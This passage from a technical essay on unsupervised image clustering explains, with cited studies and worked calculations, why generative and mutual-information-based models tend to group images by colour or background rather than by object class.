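The researchers also used labels to choose settings on one dataset, then applied those settings to another. When they changed both the dataset and the disentanglement score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials. These experiments tested continuous latents on fairly simple images, so the percentages do not apply to clusters in CIFAR-10. But the experiments show that the ambiguity is a practical problem, since two runs with the same objective and data can produce quite different representations.

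### Learning several partitions at once

A model can use more than one partition. Willetts, Roberts and Holmes (2019) observe in *Disentangling to Cluster* that one could group pictures of house numbers by digit, digit colour, background colour or typeface. A single code that recorded all of these would need a value for every combination. With ten colours and four shapes, a single code needs 40 clusters, whereas two separate codes need 10 + 4 = 14.

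Fabian Falck, Haoting Zhang and colleagues developed this idea in *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders*, whose model separated digit from background colour in SVHN's house numbers. They call each partition a facet. Facet j has its own cluster code cⱼ and its own continuous latent zⱼ, and each value of the code selects a Gaussian from which the model draws zⱼ. With J facets, the full model is

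p(x, z, c) = p(x | z) · Πⱼ p(zⱼ | cⱼ) · p(cⱼ), with j running from 1 to J

The product makes the facets independent before the model receives an image, but the parity example shows that independence is not enough to make them follow recognisable properties. Falck and colleagues rely on the architecture for that. Their encoder has a shared chain of layers from which the facets' latents branch off at different depths, one after little processing and the other after more. The decoder mirrors this arrangement. Training begins with the deeper facet alone and gradually fades in the other.

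To find out what each facet had learned, Falck and colleagues trained supervised classifiers to predict known properties from the facet's continuous latent. For 3DShapes, a dataset of computer-drawn rooms, they used two subsets of 4,800 images each. One varied the floor colour and the other varied the wall colour, with the other colours fixed in each.

| Dataset | Property to predict | Accuracy from shallower facet | Accuracy from deeper facet |
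|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digit | 17% | 95% |
| 3DShapes, varying floor | object shape | 95% | 32% |
| 3DShapes, varying floor | floor colour | 20% | 100% |
| 3DShapes, varying wall | object shape | 98% | 24% |
| 3DShapes, varying wall | wall colour | 73% | 100% |
| SVHN | digit | 69% | 22% |

Guessing would give 25% for the four shapes and 10% for the ten colours. In the rooms with varying floors, the separation was therefore good in both directions. In the rooms with varying walls, the shape facet contained a lot of information about colour. Falck and colleagues also swapped the style or colour latents of two images before decoding them. On MNIST and 3DShapes, this usually changed the style or colour and preserved the digit or shape, but it worked less well on SVHN.

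Depth alone evidently does not determine what a latent learns. On MNIST, the deeper facet learned digit identity, as one would expect if deeper layers captured more abstract content. On 3DShapes and SVHN, however, the deeper facet learned colour, and the shallower one learned shape or digit. In the four-layer ladder that Willetts and colleagues trained on SVHN, digits appeared in the deeper third layer and clusters of colour temperature in the second. On 3DShapes, the deepest facet had only two continuous values and was trained alone at first, so it may have learned whichever simple property accounted for most of the variation.

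When used for clustering, the two-facet model reached 92% on MNIST and 56% on SVHN. VaDE, which has a single partition, reached 27% to 31% on SVHN. These figures are not comparable with ClusterGAN's, because Falck and colleagues used 25 clusters per facet for MNIST and 200 in the digit facet for SVHN, so several clusters could represent the same digit. Willetts and colleagues used 50 clusters for the digits and reported 38% on SVHN, compared with 25% for a similar model with a single layer of latents.

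Separating the facets also took a lot of tuning. Falck and colleagues chose settings partly by how well the facets separated and partly by label accuracy, where labels existed. The number of continuous values in the style or colour facet had to fall within a narrow range, around 2 for 3DShapes and around 5 for MNIST and SVHN. When they replaced the ladder with an encoder that the facets shared up to its last layer, results varied widely between seeds, and the successful run they illustrate was one of more than 100. Using several codes removes the need to choose between colour and shape, but the data still do not determine which properties the codes will capture.

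### Class labels as a standard

Whether the blue and white groups from CIFAR-10 count as a failure depends on what one wants from a partition. Most research on image clustering takes the class labels as the standard. Mukherjee and colleagues treated the loss of higher-level meaning as a shortcoming to correct, and Ye and colleagues ranked methods by their agreement with the classes. Class labels are a practical standard because they are the same for every method and record a distinction that people demonstrably care about. Falck and colleagues accept that a class label usually corresponds to meaningful structure and report label accuracy themselves.

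They nevertheless call using a single label as ground truth an arbitrary and incomplete way to pose the problem. Citing *Clustering: Science or art?* (2012) by Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon, they say that a clustering's quality depends on its usefulness for a particular task. Luu (2011) supports this view in *Approach to Evaluating Clustering Using Classification Labelled Data*, having compared common clustering algorithms and found that each gave the better partitions in some cases, so an algorithm's usefulness depended on the task. In *Evaluation of Multiple Clustering Solutions*, Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek argue that nobody has satisfactorily settled how to evaluate new clustering algorithms, and they propose including a human researcher's judgement in the process.

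Labels can mislead in several ways. One class may form several distant groups, as stealth bombers and propeller planes might, and two classes may overlap so much that no gap separates them. A method that sets unusual images aside as outliers loses accuracy, because every image in a labelled dataset has a class. In the two-factor example, the background partition scores 0.5 against shape labels but would score 1.0 against background labels. A low score therefore shows that the partition differs from the labelled one, but the model may still have found some other regularity.

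But this objection has a limit, because a random division of the images into ten groups also matches the data perfectly and is useless. Anyone who rejects the class labels as a standard has to name another purpose and measure success against it. The blue and white groups might suit someone arranging photographs by colour, but not someone counting birds. Most published work on CIFAR-10 aims to recover the ten classes, and by that standard ClusterGAN's 28% is a poor result.

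The purpose can also affect the result before clustering starts, through the choice of features. Willetts and colleagues trained on raw pixels because a network trained to classify house numbers might discard colour early, as irrelevant to the digit. That would help a user who wants to group the pictures by digit, but leave little colour information for a user who wants to group them by colour.

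## Why colour and background tend to win

If the data do not determine the partition, something in the model or its training must. In the simplest generative models, a sum over pixels determines it, and a short calculation shows which partition the sum favours.

### Squared error, pixel by pixel

In a basic Gaussian mixture, every cluster has one average image μₖ, and the model adds independent Gaussian noise of the same fixed variance σ² to every pixel. The log-probability of an image x in cluster k is then

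log p(x | c = k) = −‖x − μₖ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where ‖x − μₖ‖² is the squared error summed over all pixels. The value of a partition therefore depends on how much squared error it removes, compared with using a single average image for the whole dataset.

In the two-factor example, the background covers 700 pixels and the object 100. Each of these pixels lies 0.3 from its overall mean, so it contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error. If the code follows the background, each cluster's average image has the right background, and the error falls by 700 × 0.09 = 63 per image. If the code follows shape, the error falls by 100 × 0.09 = 9. If the code follows parity, each cluster pairs a dark image with a light one and a square with a cross, so both average images equal the overall average and the error doesn't fall at all.

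To turn these figures into log-likelihood, one divides by 2σ² and subtracts ln 2, because each of the two clusters has probability 1/2. With σ = 0.3, the gains per image are:

| What the code follows | Squared error removed | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 63 | 349.3 nats |
| Shape | 9 | 49.3 nats |
| Parity | 0 | 0 nats |

For the parity split, the two components are identical, so the mixture is the same as a single Gaussian. If training also fits σ to the remaining error, the gains for background and shape become 1,064 and 68 nats. This proves that, for this kind of model, the background split fits better than any other way of dividing the four images into two clusters.

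Changing the object is unlikely to overturn this margin. Even if the object's pixels were pure black or pure white, splitting by shape would remove only 100 × 0.25 = 25 units. Even then, the shape split would fit better only if the two backgrounds differed by less than about 0.23, instead of 0.6. But the model's assumption of equal noise variance could be changed. If the noise variance in the model were more than seven times as large for the background pixels as for the object's, the shape split would fit better.

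The dataset doesn't need two distinct kinds of background either. Suppose lightness varies smoothly across photographs and follows a bell curve. Splitting the photographs at the average lightness removes 2/π, or 64%, of the squared error due to lightness, even though no gap separates the dark images from the light ones. K-means minimises the same squared error, so it will also split a continuous range if that range accounts for enough of the pixel differences. In Krizhevsky's Tiny Images statistics, overall lightness was the largest single direction of variation.

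### A Gaussian mixture inside a VAE

A neural network can produce many different images from one cluster, so this calculation does not carry over directly to deep models. VaDE, which Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Deep Embedding*, introduced, moves the mixture from the pixels to the continuous latent. The model generates an image in three steps:

1. It draws a cluster c with probability p(c).
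2. It draws a continuous latent z from that cluster's own Gaussian, p(z | c).
3. The decoder turns z into a distribution over pixel values, p(x | z).

The decoder never receives the code itself. The code affects the image only by selecting a region of the latent space. Training maximises the usual VAE lower bound on log p(x), also known as the evidence lower bound, with the code added to the penalty:

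E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z, c | x) ‖ p(z, c))

The penalty now pulls the encoder's latents towards the mixture of Gaussians rather than a single one. To assign an image to a cluster, VaDE encodes it as z and applies Bayes' theorem:

q(c | x) = p(c) · p(z | c) / Σⱼ p(c = j) · p(z | c = j)

Jiang and colleagues derive this rule by splitting the bound into one term that does not contain the assignment and another that the rule brings to zero. The clusters therefore follow whatever separates the latents, and the reconstruction term strongly influences what the latents contain. With Gaussian pixels, this term is again a squared error divided by a noise variance. VaDE's latent has only ten numbers, too few to describe a colour photograph in full, so they probably capture mainly the properties that reduce the pixel error most, such as lightness and background. By the data-processing inequality, the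 code cannot recover class information that z has lost. Such a loss could plausibly explain VaDE's roughly 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown this by measuring what those latents contain.

The pressure is much weaker when the latent has enough room. Take the two-factor example again, with σ = 0.3, a code with two values, and one continuous number for the factor that the code leaves out. The code can record either factor at a cost of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The continuous number is slightly more expensive, because the encoder's output is a bell curve and the two values must lie far enough apart to avoid confusion. If the encoder places them at m and −m with standard deviation s, under a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is

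½ · (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

With the best choice of m and s, and allowing for the occasional reconstruction error, the continuous number adds about 1.45 nats to the loss when it encodes the background and 1.32 when it encodes shape. The total is 2.0 nats with the background in the code and 2.1 with shape in the code. This difference is about 0.1 nats, compared with 300 in the plain mixture. A fully trained VAE with enough continuous capacity would therefore gain almost nothing by putting the background in its code rather than the shape.

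But training is more likely to reach some solutions than others. Jiang and colleagues report that VaDE can get stuck early in training, when the reconstruction term is still too weak. They therefore first trained an ordinary autoencoder, which learns only to reconstruct its input, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to its latents to get the initial clusters. On MNIST, a Gaussian mixture fitted to autoencoder latents reached 82% accuracy, compared with 54% for one fitted to raw pixels and 94% for the complete model. On photographs, the initial clusters may be based on lightness, and later training may not change that.

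### Codes that go unused

A VAE may also learn to reconstruct images well without using its cluster code. Dilokthanakul, Mediano and colleagues studied this in a model similar to VaDE in *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*. Their lower bound includes the penalty KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c)), where p(c) is uniform over the K clusters. The penalty is zero when the encoder gives an image equal probability of belonging to each cluster, and rises to ln K (2.30 nats for ten clusters) when the encoder chooses one with certainty. They conclude that the penalty works against clustering, and attribute this to an approximation that treats each image separately. They argue that with exact inference, the penalty would only require the clusters to be equally large on average.

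Averaged over the dataset, the penalty is

E[KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c))] = I(x;c) + KL(q(c) ‖ p(c))

where q(c) is the share of images in each cluster. The first part is the mutual information between image and code, and the second grows as the clusters become unequal. This identity holds for exact inference too, so the approximation is not the only source of the penalty.

Still, 2.30 nats is small beside the hundreds of nats that the code can save in a plain mixture. The penalty becomes decisive when another part of the model already provides the information. The continuous latent can do this, as in the calculation above, and so can a powerful decoder. An autoregressive decoder predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so once it has produced one dark background pixel, it can predict the other 699 without a code. The code would save only ln 2 nats, on the first pixel, and sending it would add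 exactly the same amount to the penalty, so using the code would not improve the bound.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues tested the balance between these terms on 10,000 points arranged along arcs of five circles, using a model with eight clusters. With the ordinary bound, the eight Gaussians became nearly identical. Without the penalty, clusters appeared but overlapped arbitrarily. The researchers then added a term they call consistency violation, which rewards confident assignments. On its own, this term tended to put most points into one large cluster. With both the penalty and the new term, and twice as much weight on the new term, the clusters matched the arcs closely. Such adjustments determine whether the model uses its code, but they don't favour objects over backgrounds, since neither term refers to a particular property of an image.

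A continuous latent that carries colour could free the code for another property, but only under three conditions. First, colour should vary smoothly, without separate clumps. If lightness follows a bell curve in the latent, one Gaussian describes it perfectly, and splitting it into dark and light gains nothing. (In the pixel mixture, the same split removed 64% of the error.) Second, the mix of colours should be much the same in every cluster. The CIFAR-10 classes don't meet this condition, since airplanes appear against sky far more often than frogs do. Third, the semantic category must produce clearer gaps in the latent than pose, size or texture, or the code may capture one of those instead. Spare capacity is not enough, as ClusterGAN shows. Its continuous latent had 50 numbers on CIFAR-10, and one code value still produced images with blue backgrounds.

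### GANs and the order of learning

A GAN's loss contains no pixel error, so the calculation for the Gaussian mixture cannot explain ClusterGAN's blue and white groups. They may arise because networks learn easily detected differences first. A discriminator can detect wrong colours in generated images by averaging pixels, long before it can distinguish a plausible bird's wing from an implausible one. The generator would then get the colours roughly right while its objects were still shapeless, leaving the encoder little besides colour with which to identify the code.

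The early solution could then persist. Once each code value has its own colour, the cross-entropy term is already close to 0, and replacing colour with object identity would barely reduce it further. This account fits the loss function but remains a hypothesis, because the images Mukherjee and colleagues published come from a trained CIFAR-10 model and cannot show what the code corresponded to early in training.

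There is more direct evidence on diffusion models. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, analysed how a denoising network learns different patterns of variation in a dataset. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along pattern k. For a linear network trained on zero-mean data with noise variance σ², the error in the weights for pattern k shrinks with training time τ in proportion to

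exp(−2ητ(σ² + λₖ))

where η is the learning rate. Patterns with high variance therefore reach their final weights first. For the images that the model generates, the time needed to reproduce a pattern's variance is roughly proportional to 1/λₖ.

In the two-factor example, the variance is 63 for background and 9 for shape, as in the squared-error calculation. A linear denoiser would therefore take about seven times as long to reproduce the variation in shape as the variation in background.

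Wang and Pehlevan also trained nonlinear networks. A multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, followed the predicted law closely on artificial Gaussian data. The effect was weaker on small photographs of faces. Among patterns whose variance had to grow during training, learning time was proportional to λ to the power −0.48, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance took about three times as long to learn, rather than ten times. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST also learned higher-variance patterns first.

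In the convolutional U-Net, a standard network for image diffusion, all the growing patterns emerged at almost the same time, and the researchers describe the bias as "essentially absent". Early samples contained locally coherent patches, whereas the multilayer perceptron had first produced the broad outlines of faces. The patterns probably emerged together because each convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood and so affects many of them at once. Networks with only four channels (separate feature maps within a layer) learned more slowly and in a clearer order than networks with 128.

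This limit matters because the networks used to cluster photographs are often convolutional too. Learning in order of variance may explain some low-level clusters, but it does not hold for all image models. The U-Net result also does not show that convolutional networks learn objects first, because small coherent patches are themselves low-level features. Diffusion training uses a squared error, so neither result directly tests a GAN's discriminator.

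Other networks also appear to learn in stages. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) cites a study by Bardone and colleagues in which a two-layer network learned different statistics of its data one after another. Simple statistics such as averages and covariances are enough to distinguish dark from light backgrounds, but a semantic category may depend on more complicated relationships between pixels.

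Once trained, a diffusion model generates images from coarse to fine. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) cites analyses in which an image's class becomes fixed at an intermediate noise level. The researchers used a diffusion model to look for clusters in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their procedure adds noise to an image, then moves it step by step towards higher probability until it reaches a peak of the noisy distribution. The peaks resemble individual images when there is little noise, and merge into broader prototypes as noise increases. The researchers compare these prototypes to everyday concepts such as "dog" or "chair".

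Whether the intermediate peaks correspond to classes depends on the images. Two equally common bell curves merge into one peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. In the two-factor example, changing the background moves an image by √252, or about 15.9, while changing the shape moves it by 6. Noise with a standard deviation below 3 leaves four peaks. Between 3 and 7.9, there are two peaks, one for dark backgrounds and one for light, so at this intermediate level the images would cluster by background. Above 7.9, there is only one peak.

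### Background pixels and the likelihood of unfamiliar images

Background also strongly affects the probability a model assigns to a whole image. In 2019, this helped explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. This known failure was a problem for researchers who had hoped to detect unfamiliar images by their low probability.

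In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained PixelCNN++ on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model whose log-probability for an image is a sum over pixels. Their main score was the chance that a randomly chosen clothing image receives a higher log-probability than a randomly chosen digit, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.091, so digits usually received higher probability than clothes. Across images, the log-probability had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Digit images have more black pixels, which the model could predict with great confidence.

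The researchers then trained a second model with the same architecture on deliberately damaged images. They replaced randomly chosen pixels with other values, typically 10% to 20% of them, in order to destroy the objects but preserve general background statistics. Their new score was the difference between the two log-probabilities:

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the model trained on damaged images. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. With this correction, the detection score rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for clothes and digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Maps of individual pixels showed that the background dominated the original score on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, while the object dominated the corrected one. The method did require some outside information, since the researchers used a third dataset to choose the amount of damage.

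Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, later disputed the interpretation. They argue that an unfamiliar image can have a high probability density without any paradox, and that a ratio between two models is a principled test rather than a repair. For example, a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, where the log-density exceeds that of a typical sample by about 500 nats, yet samples almost never fall near it. Even a perfectly accurate model would therefore assign high density to an unfamiliar dataset concentrated there. This argument changes the interpretation of the 2019 failure, but not the measured influence of background pixels.

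The relevance to clustering is limited. PixelCNN++ has no cluster code, so Ren and colleagues did not test any partition. A pixel can also contribute a lot to the total log-probability without helping to separate clusters. The corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so dividing the dataset by its colour would gain nothing. A background has to vary between images for the code to represent it, as the sky, grass and white studio backdrops in CIFAR-10 do.

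### Digits on one background and on two

MNIST images differ in little but the handwriting, so comparing their pixels helps group them by digit. Jiang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both measured almost 54% accuracy on MNIST for a Gaussian mixture on raw pixels. Ye and colleagues measured only 21% for the same method on CIFAR-10.

When VaDE was given seven clusters for the ten digits, Jiang and colleagues found that it combined similar-looking digits, such as 4 with 9 and 3 with 8. With fourteen, it separated fat zeros from thin zeros and upright 1s from slanted 1s, whose strokes overlap very little even though people regard them as the same digit. VaDE evidently followed visual differences in both cases, and with ten clusters the largest of these differences happened to match the digits fairly well. The model is therefore biased towards whatever dominates the pixels, whether or not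 that is the semantic category.

Reverse MNIST comes close to testing this directly. According to *Deep Fair Discriminative Clustering* (2021), it consists of the 60,000 MNIST training images and a copy of each with black and white exchanged, so every digit appears on both backgrounds. *Deep Fair Clustering via Maximizing and Minimizing Mutual Information* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on this dataset. K-means on an autoencoder's latents reached 41% accuracy, and at least one of its clusters contained images with only one background colour. If all ten clusters were like this, accuracy could not exceed 50%, because the cluster matched to a digit would contain at most half of that digit's images. The result is consistent with a partition driven largely by background, but the published scores don't show how many clusters had a single background colour.

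ClusterGAN, which reached 95% on ordinary MNIST, scored only 20% here, with an NMI of 0.09. Its least mixed cluster was about 98% one background colour, but the scores do not show how mixed the others were. Poor training may account for part of the drop. In the same comparison, ClusterGAN placed only 38% of images correctly on a combination of MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, while the autoencoder with k-means placed 76%.

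## Mutual information between the cluster code and the image

A generator can match the training images perfectly without using its cluster code, and an ordinary GAN's loss doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) adds a term that rewards mutual information between the code and the generated image. ClusterGAN has almost the same term in its loss but still produced blue and white clusters on CIFAR-10. The term's derivation helps explain why.

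### InfoGAN's lower bound

Write x for the generated image G(z, c). The quantity to maximise is

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x)

The first part is known, because researchers choose how often each code value occurs. For K equally likely values it is ln K. The second part depends on P(c|x), the probability that the generator received code c, given that it produced image x. Calculating this would mean considering every noise value that could have led to the image. Chen and colleagues therefore train a network Q to guess the code from the image, and derive a bound that needs only its guesses:

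1. By definition, −H(c|x) = E[log P(c|x)], where the average is over pairs of a code and an image generated from it.
2. Adding and subtracting log Q(c|x) turns this into E[log Q(c|x)] + E[log P(c|x) − log Q(c|x)].
3. For any one image, the second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(·|x) and Q(·|x), which is never negative.
4. Leaving it out can only lower the total, so:

I(c; G(z,c)) ≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|x)]

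The right-hand side is easy to estimate without real images. One draws a code and some noise, generates an image, and takes the logarithm of the probability that Q gives to the code. With ten codes, if Q always gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2.303 − 0.105, or about 2.20 nats. If the generator ignores the code, the best possible Q gives every code a probability of 0.1, and the bound is 0.

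The gap between the bound and the true mutual information is the divergence dropped in step 4. Training Q narrows this gap, and training the generator raises the mutual information. Chen and colleagues subtract λ times the bound from the usual GAN loss, with λ = 1 for discrete codes. In most of their experiments, Q shares its convolutional layers with the discriminator, so it adds very little computation.

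On MNIST, with a uniform code of ten values, the bound quickly rose to about 2.30 nats, the maximum. The mutual information stayed low in an ordinary GAN with the same code, where Q was trained but the generator received no reward. Changing the code usually changed the digit in InfoGAN, but altered the images in no clear way in the ordinary GAN. When each InfoGAN code value was matched to a digit, the code could be used to classify MNIST images with an error of 5%.

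An ordinary GAN can still produce images that depend on its code, however. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another architecture might give higher mutual information, and a stripped-down version of ClusterGAN did so without a recovery term. A classifier could match its images to their codes 97% of the time. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are this accurate, so the mutual information was at least 2.10 of a possible 2.30 nats. ClusterGAN's narrow noise distribution, which makes the code hard to ignore, probably explains the difference.

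### The same term in ClusterGAN

ClusterGAN's encoder does the job of Q. With L for InfoGAN's bound, the average cross-entropy over generated images is

E[H(z_c, F_c(G(z)))] = −E[log Q(c|x)] = ln K − L

ClusterGAN minimises this average multiplied by β_c, which is equivalent to maximising β_c · L because the constant β_c · ln K does not affect training. The squared error for the noise similarly rewards mutual information between the image and the continuous latent, because the negative log of a Gaussian density with fixed variance is a squared error plus a constant.

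ClusterGAN's β_c of 10 isn't directly comparable with InfoGAN's λ of 1, because the adversarial terms in the two losses have different scales. But the run that produced the background clusters was already maximising mutual information between the code and the image. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how close the bound came to ln 10 on CIFAR-10. Even if it fell short, making the codes easier to recover from the images wouldn't require them to correspond to objects.

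### Any balanced partition reaches the ceiling

When the image determines the code with certainty, mutual information depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on what the images in each cluster have in common. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K clusters are the same size.

In the two-factor example, a code that follows the background, the shape or the parity divides the four images into two equal clusters, so all three codes score ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The Gaussian mixture on pixels strongly favoured the background and gained nothing from parity. Mutual information removes this preference for the background but doesn't create one for shape.

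The twelve images of airplanes, birds and frogs can be divided into three groups of four in 5,775 ways, and every one of these partitions scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats. One of them is the partition into classes. The earlier partition by background scores only 0.96 nats, because its clusters contain two, three and seven images. Maximizing mutual information would therefore favour the classes over the backgrounds, but not over any of the other 5,774 equal partitions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten equal clusters, the number of tied partitions has almost 50,000 digits. They include the partition into the ten classes and the partition into ten equal bands of average brightness, which both score 2.303 nats.

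Chen and colleagues write that it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations, and that a useful unsupervised method must in effect guess which tasks people will want to use it for. Their example of an unnatural task is deciding whether an image contains an even or odd number of red pixels. If even and odd images were equally common, a two-valued code for this property would maximise their own objective.

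Their experiments with pictures of chairs also illustrate the ambiguity, though with a continuous code. The code captured a chair's rotation in one configuration and its width in another. The listed learning rates are the same, and only the weights on the mutual-information terms differ. Both configurations rewarded a readable code, but the settings influenced which property it captured.

Unlike the mutual information, the bound that InfoGAN maximises depends on how well Q can learn to predict the code from the image. If Q were a linear classifier, it could predict a code that followed either the background or the shape in the two-factor example, so either could bring the bound close to 0.693 nats. It could not predict a code that followed parity, because no weighted sum of pixels separates the two parity groups, so the bound would be 0. Q would also learn background faster than shape at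 first. If its weights all start at zero, the first training step changes its log-odds seven times as much for background as for shape, because the background has seven times as many pixels.

This advantage is temporary in the example, but it could be enough to determine the code. Chen and colleagues observed that the mutual-information bound always converged before the usual GAN losses. This fits the earlier suggestion that the code settles on colour before the generator can produce recognisable objects, although they did not test it on CIFAR-10.

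### Digits on coloured backgrounds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Compensation for Deep Conditional Generative Networks*, created a dataset in which the cluster code could represent either colour or digit. They took digits from MNIST, balanced the ten classes, and gave the images 100 background colours spaced evenly around the colour wheel. The training set has 108,503 images. Grouping them by digit or by ten equal ranges of the colour wheel gives ten almost equal clusters, so either partition would reach about 2.30 nats of mutual information.

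The generator's input was a ten-value code, three numbers intended for the red, green and blue values of the background, and 87 noise values. To score a model, the researchers generated 1,000 images at a time, matched each code value to a digit, and used a classifier to check whether the images showed that digit. The classifier was over 99.4% accurate on test images. It also had categories for plain colour and random noise, so that a ruined image wouldn't count as a digit.

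| Model | Labels used in training | Accuracy of the code |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | no | 15.3% |
| New architecture without extra connections | no | 68.5% |
| StyleGAN | no | 79.2% |
| New architecture with extra connections (ICGAN) | no | 90.3% |
| InfoGAN | yes | 97.3% |

InfoGAN tended to assign its ten code values to ten ranges of colour. A code that followed only colour would score about 10%, so the score of 15.3% is consistent with this. InfoGAN's continuous latent had three numbers set aside for the background, but this was evidently not enough to keep colour out of the code.

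For the supervised version, Wang and colleagues added a second cross-entropy loss, computed on real images and their digit labels. This loss specifies that the first code value should mean 0, the second 1, and so on, which mutual information cannot do. With both losses, accuracy rose to 97.3%.

The three other models were trained without labels and still reached 68.5% to 90.3%, using the same kind of reward for a readable code. ICGAN, the best of these, feeds the latent input into every layer of the generator, where it scales and shifts the feature maps. The researchers switched off the most influential units layer by layer and found that the earlier layers determined the shape of the digit and the last two its background. A different architecture can therefore produce a much better partition under the same objective, as expected if the objective itself does not favour one partition over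 another.

It is less clear why the architectures helped. The continuous numbers may have encoded the colour, leaving the code free to represent the digit. This fits ICGAN and StyleGAN, in which the three numbers changed the background smoothly around the colour wheel. However, the version without the extra connections got 68.5% of digits right even though its backgrounds followed those numbers no better than chance. The supervised InfoGAN also controlled colour poorly, despite its high digit accuracy.

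The experiment is not entirely fair to InfoGAN either. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own architecture, and they concede that InfoGAN might separate the digits without labels under other settings. InfoGAN also suffered from mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image, and its images were clearly worse than the other models' by the usual measure of quality, so poor images may explain some of its low score. The evidence for the colour ranges is a figure with sample images, and the researchers did not measure how much the code revealed about colour.

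### Clustering without a generator

Mutual information is also an objective for discriminative clustering, which uses no generator. A network takes a real image and outputs probabilities p(c|x) for the K clusters, and training raises I(x;c) over the dataset. This is simpler than InfoGAN's problem, because the network supplies p(c|x) directly, and averaging its outputs over many images gives the cluster sizes. John Bridle, Anthony Heading and David MacKay introduced this use in 1992, according to the 2025 tutorial by Ohl and colleagues. Bridle's group described H(c) as the model's fairness, meaning how equally it uses the clusters, and a low H(c|x) as its firmness.

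A partition can be perfectly fair and firm, and still be wrong. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, demonstrate this with two equally common bell curves of the same width. The sensible boundary lies halfway between their centres. An alternative partition puts everything between the two centres into one cluster, and everything outside them into the other. This cuts both bell curves in half. As the boundaries become sharp, the loss in mutual information approaches

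ln 2 − H(β)

where β is the share of the data between the centres, and H(β) is the entropy of a two-way split with shares β and 1 − β.

The bell curves from the introduction, with centres at −1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, give β = 0.49865. The sensible boundary places 93% of points in the cluster of the curve that produced them. The alternative places 50% correctly, which is chance level, and its clusters contain no information about which curve a point came from. Yet its mutual information is only 0.000004 nats lower than that of the sensible boundary.

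Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues (2014), in *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering*, had already given an example in which the wrong partition has higher mutual information. The data lie in two blocks on a line, separated by a gap, and one block has twice as many points as the other. Splitting at the gap gives 0.637 nats, while cutting through the larger block so that each cluster gets half the points gives 0.693 nats.

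They trace the problem to mutual information's dependence on probabilities alone. Dividing the line into narrow bins and shuffling them removes the gap but leaves the mutual information between bin and cluster unchanged. Likewise, any one-to-one re-encoding of the images, such as applying the same scramble to the pixels of every picture, preserves their mutual information with a given partition. Mutual information therefore does not depend on which images resemble one another.

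Ver Steeg and colleagues attribute the earlier success of several methods based on mutual information to estimation error. Those methods estimated uncertainty from a limited number of points, and points near a boundary looked uncertain. A boundary through a gap has few points near it, so it scored better. With more data, this uncertainty shrinks and the preference for equal clusters outweighs it. In their simulation, the natural split scored higher than the equal split in small samples but lower in large ones. They propose deliberately measuring the uncertainty at limited sample sizes, by comparing each point's distance to its kth nearest neighbour overall with its distance to its kth nearest neighbour in the same cluster.

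The preference for equal-sized clusters does no harm on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size. The problem there is that mutual information ignores whether images resemble each other. Only the network can make similar images likely to share a cluster, and it does so by giving them similar outputs, unless training makes it very sensitive to small differences. For example, logistic regression can switch clusters only once along a line, so it could not separate the middle section between the two bell curves from the parts on either side. It would put its boundary halfway between the curves.

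The 2025 tutorial considers the opposite extreme, a model with no network that stores separate cluster probabilities for each data point. Maximising mutual information then produces a balanced partition unrelated to the points' positions. Mutual information alone cannot favour one such partition over another, so researchers have long added restrictions that can. Andreas Krause, Pietro Perona and Ryan Gomes penalised large weights in 2010, and in 2017 Weihua Hu and colleagues required an image to stay in the same cluster after a small disturbance.

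Mutual information can work well in practice. In one of their 2022 experiments, Ohl and colleagues trained a small network on points from three Gaussians and a fourth distribution that produced extreme outliers. Plain mutual information reached an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.939, close to the 0.989 of a model given the true distributions, while k-means scored 0. For points in two dimensions, the smoothness of the network was evidently enough of a restriction for the objective to work well.

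### GEMINI and the return of pixel distance

To build resemblance into the objective itself, the 2022 paper starts from another way of writing mutual information:

I(x;c) = E[KL(p(x|c) ‖ p(x))]

This is the average divergence between the images in one cluster and the images in the whole dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes no account of how far apart images are. If two clusters have no images in common, it makes no difference whether their images are nearly identical or completely unlike each other. Ohl and colleagues replace the divergence with a distance D of the user's choice, and call the result generalised mutual information, or GEMINI. One version compares each cluster with the whole dataset, and another compares pairs of clusters:

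E[D(p(x|c), p(x))] or E[D(p(x|c₁), p(x|c₂))]

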